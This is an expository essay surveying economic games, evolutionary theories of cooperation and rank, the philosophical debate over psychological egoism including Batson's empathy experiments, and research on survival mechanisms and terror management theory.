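Economists study generosity between strangers with games played for real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A player who wanted only money would keep the whole sum. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally and 5 per cent gave all of it.

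These results depend on the setting. Giving falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. When Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014, they confirmed most of his results but found that people gave less if the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player. If people valued a stranger's gain at some fixed rate, an option they did not use should not change how much they give. The option to take money may change their idea of what a decent person would do.

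In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, in which case neither gets anything. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students usually offer between 40 and 45 per cent and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income makes little difference.

Almost all the earlier players had been students, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports average ultimatum offers ranging from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer out of 21, although most offers were low. The Au and Gnau of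 Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. In their societies, a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt the giver can call in later.

Ultimatum offers are weak evidence of generosity, since a selfish player who fears rejection will also offer a good share. Henrich and colleagues therefore used the rejection rates in each society to estimate which offer would have earned the most there. Average offers were higher than this estimate in every society they could test except the Hadza of Tanzania. The Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers but still offered 37 per cent on average. However, the players could not have known these rejection rates in advance, and a cautious person might offer more to avoid the risk of rejection.

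In public-goods games, players can contribute to a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. The Machiguenga contributed 22 per cent on average, and none contributed everything. The Orma of Kenya contributed 58 per cent. They compared the game to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for schools and roads. In the dictator game, the Orma most often gave half, the Hadza most often gave a tenth, and every Tsimané player gave something.

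Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and by how much they gained from working with others outside the family. Ultimatum offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in offers between societies. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers. The study covered few societies, and it is uncertain whether markets make people fairer, since people who deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade. In a second round of experiments, market integration again predicted higher offers, as did membership of a world religion. But *Social preferences across different populations* notes that Engel's wider survey of dictator games may suggest a different conclusion.

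Low offers do not show that people are selfish elsewhere in their lives. In an essay for the website Evonomics, Henrich writes that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings, and that people who make low offers favour their family and local network over strangers. The Hadza share meat widely, although many hunters look for ways to avoid sharing and do it because they fear gossip and exclusion. Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their catch at the edge of camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and let others find it and share it out.

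### Why help a stranger who will not return?

Tit-for-tat cannot explain generosity in a single anonymous game, because the players have no chance of meeting again. Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think people care about fairness even in such games. Fehr and others call this strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate and to punish those who do not, at a personal loss and without expecting anything in return.

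Their best-known evidence is a public-goods experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. They put 240 students in groups of four and changed the groups every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Each unit a player contributed returned 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. In some rounds players could also punish another player by paying one unit to take three away from them. Punishers could not benefit from the target's later behaviour, but 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

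Boyd and Richerson explain how such a disposition could have evolved by cultural group selection. Within a group, people who give something up to help everyone lose out to those who don't. Groups with many helpers may do better than other groups, but migration and intermarriage soon make neighbouring groups genetically similar, so selection between them has little effect. Culture can keep groups different because newcomers adopt local customs and group members punish anyone who breaks them. Punishment can sustain almost any custom, including useless ones, but customs that help a group cooperate can spread when the group conquers its neighbours, attracts migrants or is imitated. Over time, genes for learning and following norms may spread too, since people who ignore norms suffer for it.

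In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that neighbouring societies differ more than ten times as much culturally as genetically, relative to the variation within them, which gives cultural selection plenty of variation to act on. But in 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson had estimated, from how often groups in New Guinea disappeared, that a custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the extinction of groups. This process could therefore explain some old institutions, but not rapid social change.

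Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner replied in 2011 that many supporters of strong reciprocity confuse how a behaviour works with why it evolved. A disposition to be fair can cost people money in one unusual laboratory game and still increase their lifetime reproduction on average.

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby made a more specific version of this argument in 2011. Ancestral humans could rarely be certain that they would never see a stranger again, and refusing to help someone who would return was a much larger mistake than helping someone who would not. With b = 3 and c = 1 again, and a stranger who plays tit-for-tat, helping him loses 1 if he will not return. If he would return for ten meetings in all, mutual help gains 20, while cheating him gains 3 once, so refusing forgoes 17. Helping is therefore better on average if the chance that he will return is more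 than one in 18. In Delton and colleagues' computer simulations, selection produced agents that often helped even when the evidence suggested they would meet a partner only once.

The result depends partly on which strategies the simulated agents can use. Matthew Zefferman argued in 2014 that helping in one-off encounters disappears from the model if agents can use a wider range of strategies. If an agent can refuse at first and repair the relationship later, mistakenly refusing a stranger does the agent much less harm. In 2024 Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Fehr reported models in which players could choose how much to give. Repeated meetings and competition between groups reliably produced cooperation only when combined, and the researchers found that an experiment in Papua New Guinea fitted this combined explanation. This makes it less likely that either side of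 the dispute has a complete explanation.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and West question whether the games are evidence of concern for others. In 2013 they had some people play a public-goods game without knowing that other players existed. These people put money into a "black box" that returned some amount, and they contributed about as much as people who knew the real rules. When the researchers made it clearer how contributions benefited others, people contributed less. In a later study with El Mouden, they found that people who match others' contributions also do so when playing with computers, which gain nothing from the money. Much of what looks like generosity in these games may therefore be confusion, and the usual decline in contributions may be players learning how to earn more.

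This is a strong objection to measuring concern for others by contributions in public-goods games. It is less convincing for dictator games, which have almost nothing to misunderstand, or for people who turn down free money because they think an offer is unfair. But people in a laboratory know they are being studied. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this problem in 2013 by having an actor at a Las Vegas bus stop give people casino chips while a stranger stood nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment gave the stranger any, even when the actor mentioned they could share.

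Alain Cohn and colleagues got a very different result with lost property. They handed in more than 17,000 wallets at front desks in 40 countries, and reported in 2019 that employees contacted the owner 40 per cent of the time when the wallet had no money in it and 51 per cent of the time when it held about 13 dollars. The people in Las Vegas had a windfall and no obvious duty to share it, while the employees had something that belonged to someone else. Both results make sense if people care more about not wronging strangers, or not seeing themselves as thieves, than about making strangers richer. That would also help explain why the option of taking money affects giving in the dictator game. These field studies are better evidence than the games of how people behave, but they do not show which kind of selection produced the behaviour.

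### Rank by threat and rank by skill

People also compete with the neighbours they cooperate with. In 2001 Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two ways of gaining rank: dominance, where a person gets deference through force or the threat of it, and prestige, where others defer freely because they value the person's skill or knowledge.

Dominance exists in many animals. An individual that can take food or mates from others may leave more offspring, but fighting can harm even the winner. Suppose food is worth 2 and losing a fight is worth −6. An animal with an 80 per cent chance of winning gains 0.4 on average by fighting, while its opponent, with a 20 per cent chance, loses 4.4. The weaker animal does better to give way, and once it does, the stronger one gets the food without a fight. Selection can therefore favour both a drive to gain rank and a readiness to submit.

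Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige exists because humans depend on learning from others. A young hunter who can stay close to the best hunter in camp will learn more than one who can't. Learners therefore compete for access to skilled people by offering them gifts, help and respect, which gives people a reason to become skilled and to share what they know. On this account, people watch and approach those with prestige but avoid those who dominate them. Prestige should be rare or absent in animals that learn little from each other.

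Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy, Henrich and others tested the distinction in 2013 with 191 Canadian students, who worked in small groups on a problem about surviving on the Moon. Students whom the others saw as either dominant or prestigious had more influence on the group's answer. The groups liked the prestigious members but not the dominant ones. A short task among students who had just met can't show how people keep rank for years, but it suggests that intimidation works even among people who have little reason to fear each other.

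Rank can increase reproduction, though in humans the average effect is modest. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. Status therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success. The measures of status included wealth, hunting skill, political influence and physical strength, so they covered both dominance and prestige.

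The rewards of rank differ between the sexes because pregnancy and nursing limit how many offspring a female mammal can have, while a male can father many if he keeps other males away. Among elephant seals, a few large males father most of the pups and many others father none, so selection has strongly favoured size and aggression in males. Men compete by violence more than women do, as we would expect if the same process acted more weakly on human ancestors. But women also seek rank, which can bring them food, allies and safety for their children.

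In other species the pattern differs or reverses. Female spotted hyenas usually outrank the males that join their clan, and daughters take a rank just below their mother's. Élise Huchard, Dieter Lukas and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among primate populations with enough data, males won nearly all contests against females in about 17 per cent and females won nearly all contests against males in about 13 per cent. In the rest, neither sex dominated so clearly. Competition for rank therefore depends on whether animals live together, what they compete for and whether they can keep it from others, so natural selection does not inevitably produce it.

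### How far "humans are selfish" describes behaviour

The phrase is false if it means that people always take the most they can get for themselves. People in all 15 societies broke that rule in some way, and in most dictator games the majority give something when they could keep everything. The phrase better describes how people weigh their own interests against those of strangers. On average, players in dictator games keep more than two-thirds of the money, and people become less generous when nobody can see them or when they feel they owe nothing.

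How selfish people are with strangers varies widely, both between individuals and between societies. Evolved tendencies to favour relatives, repay help, guard a reputation and learn local norms would explain this better than a fixed amount of evolved selfishness, because they lead to different conduct in different circumstances.

The desire for rank can lead people to harm others or to help them. One man may threaten a rival for his food, while another may teach hunting to gain respect and leave his neighbours better off. A person may return a wallet out of concern for its owner, fear of guilt or a wish to seem honest, and we cannot tell which from records of who returned wallets.

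## Psychological egoism: whether people's ultimate motives are all self-directed

Psychological egoism holds that every ultimate desire anyone has is self-directed. It is false if even one person has ever returned a wallet because she ultimately wanted its owner to be better off. Psychological altruism is a weaker claim, that some ultimate desires are for the good of others. Its defenders can accept that people also want plenty for themselves, and that many kind acts have self-interested motives.

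Egoists disagree about what people ultimately want for themselves. Hedonists think people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) describes a broader egoism that also allows ultimate desires for one's own survival, wealth, power and prestige. If a man runs out of a burning house, a broader egoist can say that he wants to live for its own sake, while a hedonist has to say that he wants to live only to gain pleasure or avoid pain.

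Egoism and altruism could both be false. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants chimpanzees to have a tea party in the cathedral. May adds that the madman might arrange it in his will, in which case he can't be hoping to enjoy the sight. His desire concerns nobody's good. Revenge is a more familiar example, since a vengeful person may want her enemy to suffer even if she gains nothing. Such desires would refute egoism without showing that anyone has an ultimate desire for another person's good.

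Some desires involve both oneself and someone else. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, proposes classifying them by who must benefit for the desire to be satisfied. For example, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she likes it. His desire is egoistic because it is satisfied only if he enjoys the kiss. Nate sees Brenda trapped under a car and wants to be the one who saves her. His desire is altruistic, even though it is partly about himself, because it is satisfied only if she is better off.

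### Doing what one wants

Abraham Lincoln was reportedly arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought the rescue disproved his claim. Lincoln answered that he did it "to get peace of mind", because otherwise he would have worried about the old sow all day.

According to a popular argument, Lincoln's motive would be self-directed even if he had never mentioned peace of mind, because people always act on their own desires and so are always out to satisfy themselves. May traces the standard answer to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and finds two confusions in the argument. First, a person's desires need not be about that person. Lincoln's desire that the piglets live would be his own, but it would be about piglets. Second, satisfying a desire means bringing about what the person wanted, while satisfying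 a person means making her feel content. If a dying woman wants her daughter to finish university, that desire may be satisfied years after her death, when she can no longer feel content.

An egoist could define self-interest as getting whatever one wants. Egoism would then be true, but someone who wanted only to relieve strangers' pain would count as self-interested, and we would no longer learn anything about human motives from the claim.

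Lincoln's own reply was better, because he named a benefit and claimed to have acted to get it. He may have been right about himself. But an act can have a pleasant effect that was not its purpose, just as a runner wears out her shoes without running to wear them out.

Egoists have also appealed to simplicity, since they can explain every action by one kind of motive. But a simpler theory is preferable only if it explains the facts equally well. Another argument for egoism is that children learn to care about others through rewards and punishments, and therefore care only as a means to being rewarded. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and nobody rewards them. But the children may still have wanted approval, or adults may have rewarded them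 for helping in the past, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its review of this research.

Even if people learn to care about others through rewards, that care may become an end in itself. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) imagines Tom, a teenager who runs every day because he wants to make the Olympic team. He later realises he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, and no longer thinks of it as a means to anything. A hedonist would reply that Tom must now be running for pleasure, which might be true, but the story doesn't require it.

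### Butler's argument about pleasure

Butler also argued against hedonism directly. He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and thought this was because they have an appetite for food but not for stones. More generally, he thought people take pleasure in something only because they already wanted it. A father is delighted to hear that his son has recovered from an illness, but only because he wanted the boy to recover. His pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought this argument had refuted egoism so thoroughly that Butler sometimes seemed to be attacking a view already defeated.

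The standard reply, which Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson make in *Unto Others* (1998), is that a desire can come before a pleasure and still be a means to it. A man who bets on a horse is delighted when it wins because he wanted it to win, but he wanted it to win only for the money. Likewise, a hedonist can say that the father wanted his son to recover only because he expected to feel relieved. Butler's general claim also has exceptions, since a baby can enjoy its first taste of sugar without having wanted any.

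The hedonist still has to explain why the son's recovery relieves the father so much more than a stranger's would. Parents may have evolved to feel bad when their children do badly. If so, we have to compare two mechanisms that could have evolved, as Sober and Wilson do.

### Two ways to build a caring parent

Sober and Wilson concentrate on parents because nobody doubts that selection can favour parental care, whereas biologists argue about how evolutionary altruism arises. They take hedonism as their opponent because they consider it the version of egoism that is hardest to refute. Their argument has six steps:

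1. Human children need years of care, so selection has favoured parents who provide it.
2. Parents provide it because of what they want, so selection has influenced what they want.
3. Selection could have produced parents who want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, but who feel good when their children do well and bad when they do badly. It could also have produced parents who want their children to do well for its own sake, or parents with both kinds of motive.
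4. Which of these evolved depends on which were available in ancestral populations, how reliably each led parents to help, and how much energy each used.
5. Mechanisms that include an ultimate desire for the child's good were no less likely to be available and no more expensive than the purely hedonistic one, and they were more reliable.
6. Selection therefore probably gave human parents some ultimate desires for their children's good.

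Suppose two mothers hear their babies crying from hunger. Both come to believe that the baby needs food. The altruistic mother wants to do whatever will help the baby, so she feeds it. The hedonistic mother feels bad because the baby is hungry. She believes that feeding it will stop the bad feeling, and so she feeds it too. (In another version, she feels nothing yet but expects to feel bad later if she does not feed it.)

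Sober and Wilson claim only that there is no reason to think the altruistic mechanism was less available or needed more energy than the hedonistic one. Both mothers need beliefs about their babies and at least one ultimate desire. The altruist has an additional ultimate desire, while the hedonist needs additional links between her beliefs and her feelings. Nobody knows which variants existed in ancestral populations or how much energy they used, so the argument depends mainly on reliability.

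Sober and Wilson point out that the link between belief and feeling could fail. If a hedonistic mother feels distress only 95 of the 100 times she believes her baby is hungry, she has no motive to feed it the other five times. Her distress must also be strong enough to outweigh the pleasures of doing something else. Stich replies that natural selection has solved the same problem elsewhere. Humans could have had an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead they have fear, and the sight of a tiger produces much more of it than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out that the altruistic mother's motives need adjusting too, because her desire to help her child has to outweigh her other ultimate desires.

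A parent with both self-directed and altruistic motives would have a backup. If each motive leads her to help 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, both will fail only 1 per cent of the time. But backups use resources, and often none has evolved. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. Sober and Wilson do not show that the extra reliability in parents would have justified the resources it used.

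Their best argument is about learning. The hedonistic mother helps only as long as she believes that helping will make her feel better. She may feed the baby all night and feel worse in the morning, or discover that her distress fades faster if she walks out of earshot. If she learns from this, she will become less inclined to help. The altruistic mother can also be wrong about what helps, but no discovery about her own feelings would remove her reason for helping.

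### Convictions that evidence cannot change

Stich thinks this last argument is powerful but has an answer to it. People revise ordinary beliefs when they learn something that contradicts them. The mind also contains states that work like beliefs in some respects but resist such revision, and that people usually cannot detect by introspection. Stich calls these sub-doxastic, or below the level of belief. If the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, speakers follow rules of grammar stored in this way. A speaker can have completely mistaken opinions about the grammar of her language without speaking it any differently.

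The mother's conviction that she will feel bad unless she helps could be a state of the same kind, which no number of bad nights would change. Her desire to help would then be as stable as the altruistic mother's, but still instrumental, because she would want to help only to avoid feeling bad. If the egoistic mechanism was equally reliable, selection could not favour the altruistic one for its reliability. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out the possibility that parents are like this.

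In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Armin Schulz (2011) concludes that Sober and Wilson's case remains compelling, because some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and the others are too weak to establish everything he wants. Stich does show that an egoistic mechanism could be as reliable as an altruistic one, but it is harder to say how likely such a mechanism is. Selection would have had to give parents a conviction about their own feelings and protect it from evidence, when a plain desire for the child's welfare would have had the same effect. On the other hand, evolution often produces roundabout mechanisms, and fear may be one of them.

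Schulz's later *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* describes the debate as at an impasse, because egoistic mechanisms can evolve to produce the same behaviour as altruistic ones. He has suggested that how much thinking each motive requires might decide between them. An egoist has to work out how helping would benefit her, while an altruist can skip that step and may act faster. But the same consideration could favour a reflex to help that involves no ultimate desire.

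Piccinini and Schulz argue in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* that selection favours desires to help others for the others' sake when helping is so reliably beneficial across generations that nobody needs to learn to do it. Babies have needed food in every generation, so a mother's concern for her baby is a good candidate for such a desire. Which neighbours deserve help varies more, so people may do better to learn whom to help. Testing this prediction in humans requires evidence about their actual motives.

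### Whether people who feel empathy walk away

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent several decades looking for such evidence. He hypothesizes that empathy produces an ultimate desire to help another person in need. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings directed at that person, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, and contrasts it with personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety.

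People who feel empathy are more likely to help, but a defender of egoism can explain this too. Perhaps seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, especially for those who feel empathy, and they help to stop their own discomfort. Batson reasoned that people with this motive could also stop it by leaving, so if leaving is easy, many of them should leave instead of helping. People who want the other person's suffering to end have no reason to prefer leaving, because the suffering will continue after they have gone.

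In 1981 Batson and his colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actress on a recording, though the students believed they were watching her live. She explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students had learned that they could go home if they refused, and the rest that they would have to watch eight more rounds. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the students read answers very like their own, and the rest read very different ones.

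Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 per cent offered to take her place when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 per cent did when they could leave, as we would expect if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 per cent offered when leaving was difficult and 91 per cent when it was easy. Each of the four groups had only 11 students, but the researchers found the same pattern in several more experiments with other victims and other ways of making escape easy.

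In one experiment, however, they told the students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, since a person can care about someone else but care more about avoiding pain. That is reasonable, but it means that a refusal to help is weak evidence against his hypothesis. The result does suggest that sympathy for a stranger, if it is altruistic, is fairly easy to outweigh.

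### Later tests of egoistic explanations

Lincoln expected to worry about the sow all day if he left her, and someone who feels strong empathy for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving. Such a person would have a selfish reason to help even when leaving is easy. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues therefore varied how easily people believed they could stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was associated with more helping even among people who expected to stop thinking about that person.

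People might also help because they fear what others will think of them, and fear it more in cases that arouse empathy. Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested this in 1986. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student, and could then offer to spend time with her. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to read the notes objectively. Some students believed that nobody would know if they refused, because their answers went into sealed envelopes and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. In both conditions, the students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

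The review in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sealed envelope does not hide anything from God. People who believe that God punishes those who refuse to help, especially those who ignore someone they feel for, could have a selfish reason to help Janet in secret. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with non-believers, though non-believers might still feel watched.

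Sober and Wilson thought the experiments left open another egoistic explanation, that people who feel empathy help in order to relieve a bad mood. May replies that the motive they describe is incompatible with egoism because of how we should classify desires that involve two people. If a student ultimately wants Elaine's actual safety to improve her own mood, for example, she can't get what she wants unless Elaine benefits. If she only wants to feel better, anything else that improves her mood should work just as well.

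### The claim that empathy merges self and other

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people who feel close to someone stop distinguishing clearly between themselves and that person. If so, helping the other person might be a way of helping oneself. The researchers showed people seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best represented their relationship with someone they might help. They also asked to what extent people would call themselves and that person "we". These answers predicted helping, and in three studies empathy seemed to have no influence of its own.

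Batson and his colleagues found methodological problems in these studies. In two experiments that avoided those problems, they found that empathy clearly did affect helping. The circles are also poor evidence that people confuse themselves with others. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is helping herself, because she and the woman of 70 are the same person. A student's kindness towards Elaine would be egoistic in this way only if she believed that she and Elaine were the same person, not just that they were close or alike. May considers it implausible that people who feel empathy believe they exist in two bodies. The students' offers to take Elaine's place also make little sense on this view, because a student who does so moves the shocks from Elaine to herself.

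### How strong the evidence is

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the results, and he tentatively accepted that empathy produces altruistic motives. The review in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious. It concludes that he has made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but has not established altruism. Most of the experiments were small, but in 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues published a preregistered online study of 680 people, which confirmed that empathy is linked to helping.

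The main gap is that a person's motive could be neither egoistic nor altruistic. She might help Janet because she ultimately wants to do what is fair or to follow a custom, or she might help out of habit, without any ultimate desire. Batson designed his experiments to compare altruism with egoism, so they do little to exclude these alternatives, and are better evidence that egoism is false than that altruism is true. Anyone who attributes the helping to custom or habit would still have to explain why people help so much more often when they feel empathy.

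Stich adds that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students. Egoism is a claim about everyone, so it is false if some of them have altruistic motives. But such motives might still be common in some cultures and rare in others. Stich describes Emma, who as a child obeyed her community's moral rules because she feared that God would punish her. As an adult she no longer believes this, but she still wants to obey some of the rules. If a rule requires helping people in need, Stich thinks, someone like Emma may come to want to help them for its own sake. This is altruism if she wants the people to be well, but not if she only wants to keep the rule.

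### What follows from selection for reproduction

Natural selection favours traits that increase reproductive success, but this doesn't imply that humans are selfish at heart, as some people infer. An altruistic mother, who cares about her baby for its own sake, and a hedonistic one, who ultimately cares only about her own pleasure and pain, both feed their babies. Selection can favour one motive over the other only if the two lead to different behaviour or use different amounts of energy.

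We would need to examine the psychological mechanism behind an individual's behavior, as Batson tried to do, before calling any evolved creature an egoist. Psychologists can do this in humans by varying the circumstances and asking people what they feel, and the evidence is against the claim that every ultimate human desire is self-directed. Whether someone cares about her own survival is a separate question, since a person who would die for her child may still be terrified of dying.

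## The survival instinct, and evolved organisms that lack it

A woman feels fear when she runs out of a burning house, disgust when she spits out rotten meat and pain when she pulls her hand off a hot stove. Each reaction protects her life, though she may not think about staying alive at all. People often explain such behaviour by a survival instinct, as if it all came from one desire to stay alive. If the reactions come from separate mechanisms, "survival instinct" is a name for the whole set, and an animal could have some of them without the others.

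### Separate mechanisms for separate dangers

We can learn whether the mechanisms are separate by looking at cases where one of them fails. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described a Pakistani boy, born unable to feel pain, who performed in the street by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms. He died before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof. In a 2005 study, Serge Luquet and colleagues killed a small group of brain cells that promote feeding in adult mice, and the mice stopped eating and starved. Disgust can also fail on its own. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with an injury to the insula and neighbouring parts of his brain who felt less disgust than other people but reported normal fear and anger.

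If a general drive to survive controlled all these behaviours, we would expect it to make up for the missing part. The mice would have eaten because their lives depended on it. People who feel no pain can learn to check themselves for injuries, but this takes teaching and constant attention.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades tracing how rats' brains respond to danger. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a shock, and later freezes when it hears the tone alone. This response depends on the amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) calls the circuit involved a defensive survival circuit and distinguishes it from circuits for feeding, fluid balance and reproduction. Every organism has to carry out all of these functions, but how it does so depends on its body. Flies also freeze, using circuits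 that contain no amygdala, and bacteria move away from harmful chemicals without any nerve cells.

LeDoux thinks that the amygdala controls behaviour in response to a threat but does not produce the feeling of fear. When researchers show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it, the amygdala and the body respond, but the people report no fear. He concludes that information about a threat takes two routes, one to the amygdala and one to the cortex, which helps to produce the conscious feeling. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book of that name, contrasts him with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks that animals regulate their bodies better because they feel hunger, thirst and pain. Both views are compatible with separate mechanisms for separate dangers.

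### The patient who panicked without an amygdala

Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed both amygdalae of an American woman known as S.M. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders. She had told them for years that she hated both, but she was curious about the snakes and kept asking to touch the dangerous ones. A haunted house and a series of horror films did not frighten her either. She had also faced real dangers, including threats at knifepoint and gunpoint.

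Feinstein and his colleagues then tested how S.M. responded to a threat inside her own body. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports that she and two other patients with the same kind of damage all had panic attacks when they breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. The patients gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). They described the feeling as completely new. The researchers had expected no panic, because in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide.

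Science Friday's *What Scared the Fearless Woman?* explains that carbon dioxide makes the body's fluids more acidic and creates a feeling of suffocation. Some researchers think it sets off an alarm that evolved to detect suffocation, a hypothesis that *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* describes. Whether or not they are right, the three patients show that panic is possible without an amygdala, which S.M. would need to be afraid of a snake. Three patients are too few to tell us how common such reactions are.

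The suffocation alarm is also narrower than a drive to survive. It responds mainly to a build-up of carbon dioxide and only weakly to a lack of oxygen. Someone who walks into a tank full of nitrogen keeps breathing out carbon dioxide, so she feels no suffocation and can collapse without warning. The US Chemical Safety Board counted 80 deaths from nitrogen in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002. Human ancestors rarely if ever encountered air that lacked oxygen but was otherwise harmless, so natural selection did not produce an alarm for it.

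Even if a single system decides between the mechanisms, survival is not the only thing it takes into account. A hungry mouse has to leave its burrow to eat, and a cat may be outside, so its brain must somehow weigh hunger against fear. The same brain also weighs danger against the chance to mate or to retrieve a pup.

### Knowing that one will die

A person sitting in a safe room can become afraid when she remembers that she will die one day. To feel this fear, she needs a concept of death and an idea of herself in the future, neither of which a mouse needs in order to run from a cat. We should therefore not assume that a creature fears death just because it flees danger or understands death.

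The best-known psychological account of this fear is terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They assume that humans, like all other living things, have a basic tendency towards self-preservation. Humans are also intelligent enough to know that they will die. According to the theory, this combination could produce paralysing terror, which people control by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and will outlast them, and by feeling that they live up to its standards.

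The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their culture more strongly. In a typical experiment, some American participants write about their own death and others write about watching television. After a delay, everyone reads one essay praising the United States and one criticising it, then says what they think of each writer. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 broadly similar experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions.

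Such averages can be too high if researchers publish their successes and leave out their failures. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated one of the original experiments with more than 2,000 people at 21 laboratories. To check whether the result depended on expertise, some laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had approved, and others designed their own. After exclusions, the published analysis covered 1,550 people at 17 laboratories. Thinking about death raised the preference for the pro-American writer by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Neither approach produced a clear effect.

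Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the project's published plan required at least 40 people in each condition. When they counted only the laboratories that had reached this number, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data using 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, so the objection does not restore support for the original result.

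Other tests have also counted against the theory. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but corrections for selective publication gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and found that the usual exercise does make people think about death, most strongly straight afterwards. Supporters of the theory had assumed that people first suppress these thoughts, which then return, to explain why its effects appear only after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this result contradicts that assumption.

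An early version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, which covered 860 published studies, did find signs that some of the effects are real. But the standard experiment is no longer good evidence that people defend their culture to control a fear of death. The failures are not evidence against the fear itself, because the experiments tested what people do after thinking about death, not whether they fear it.

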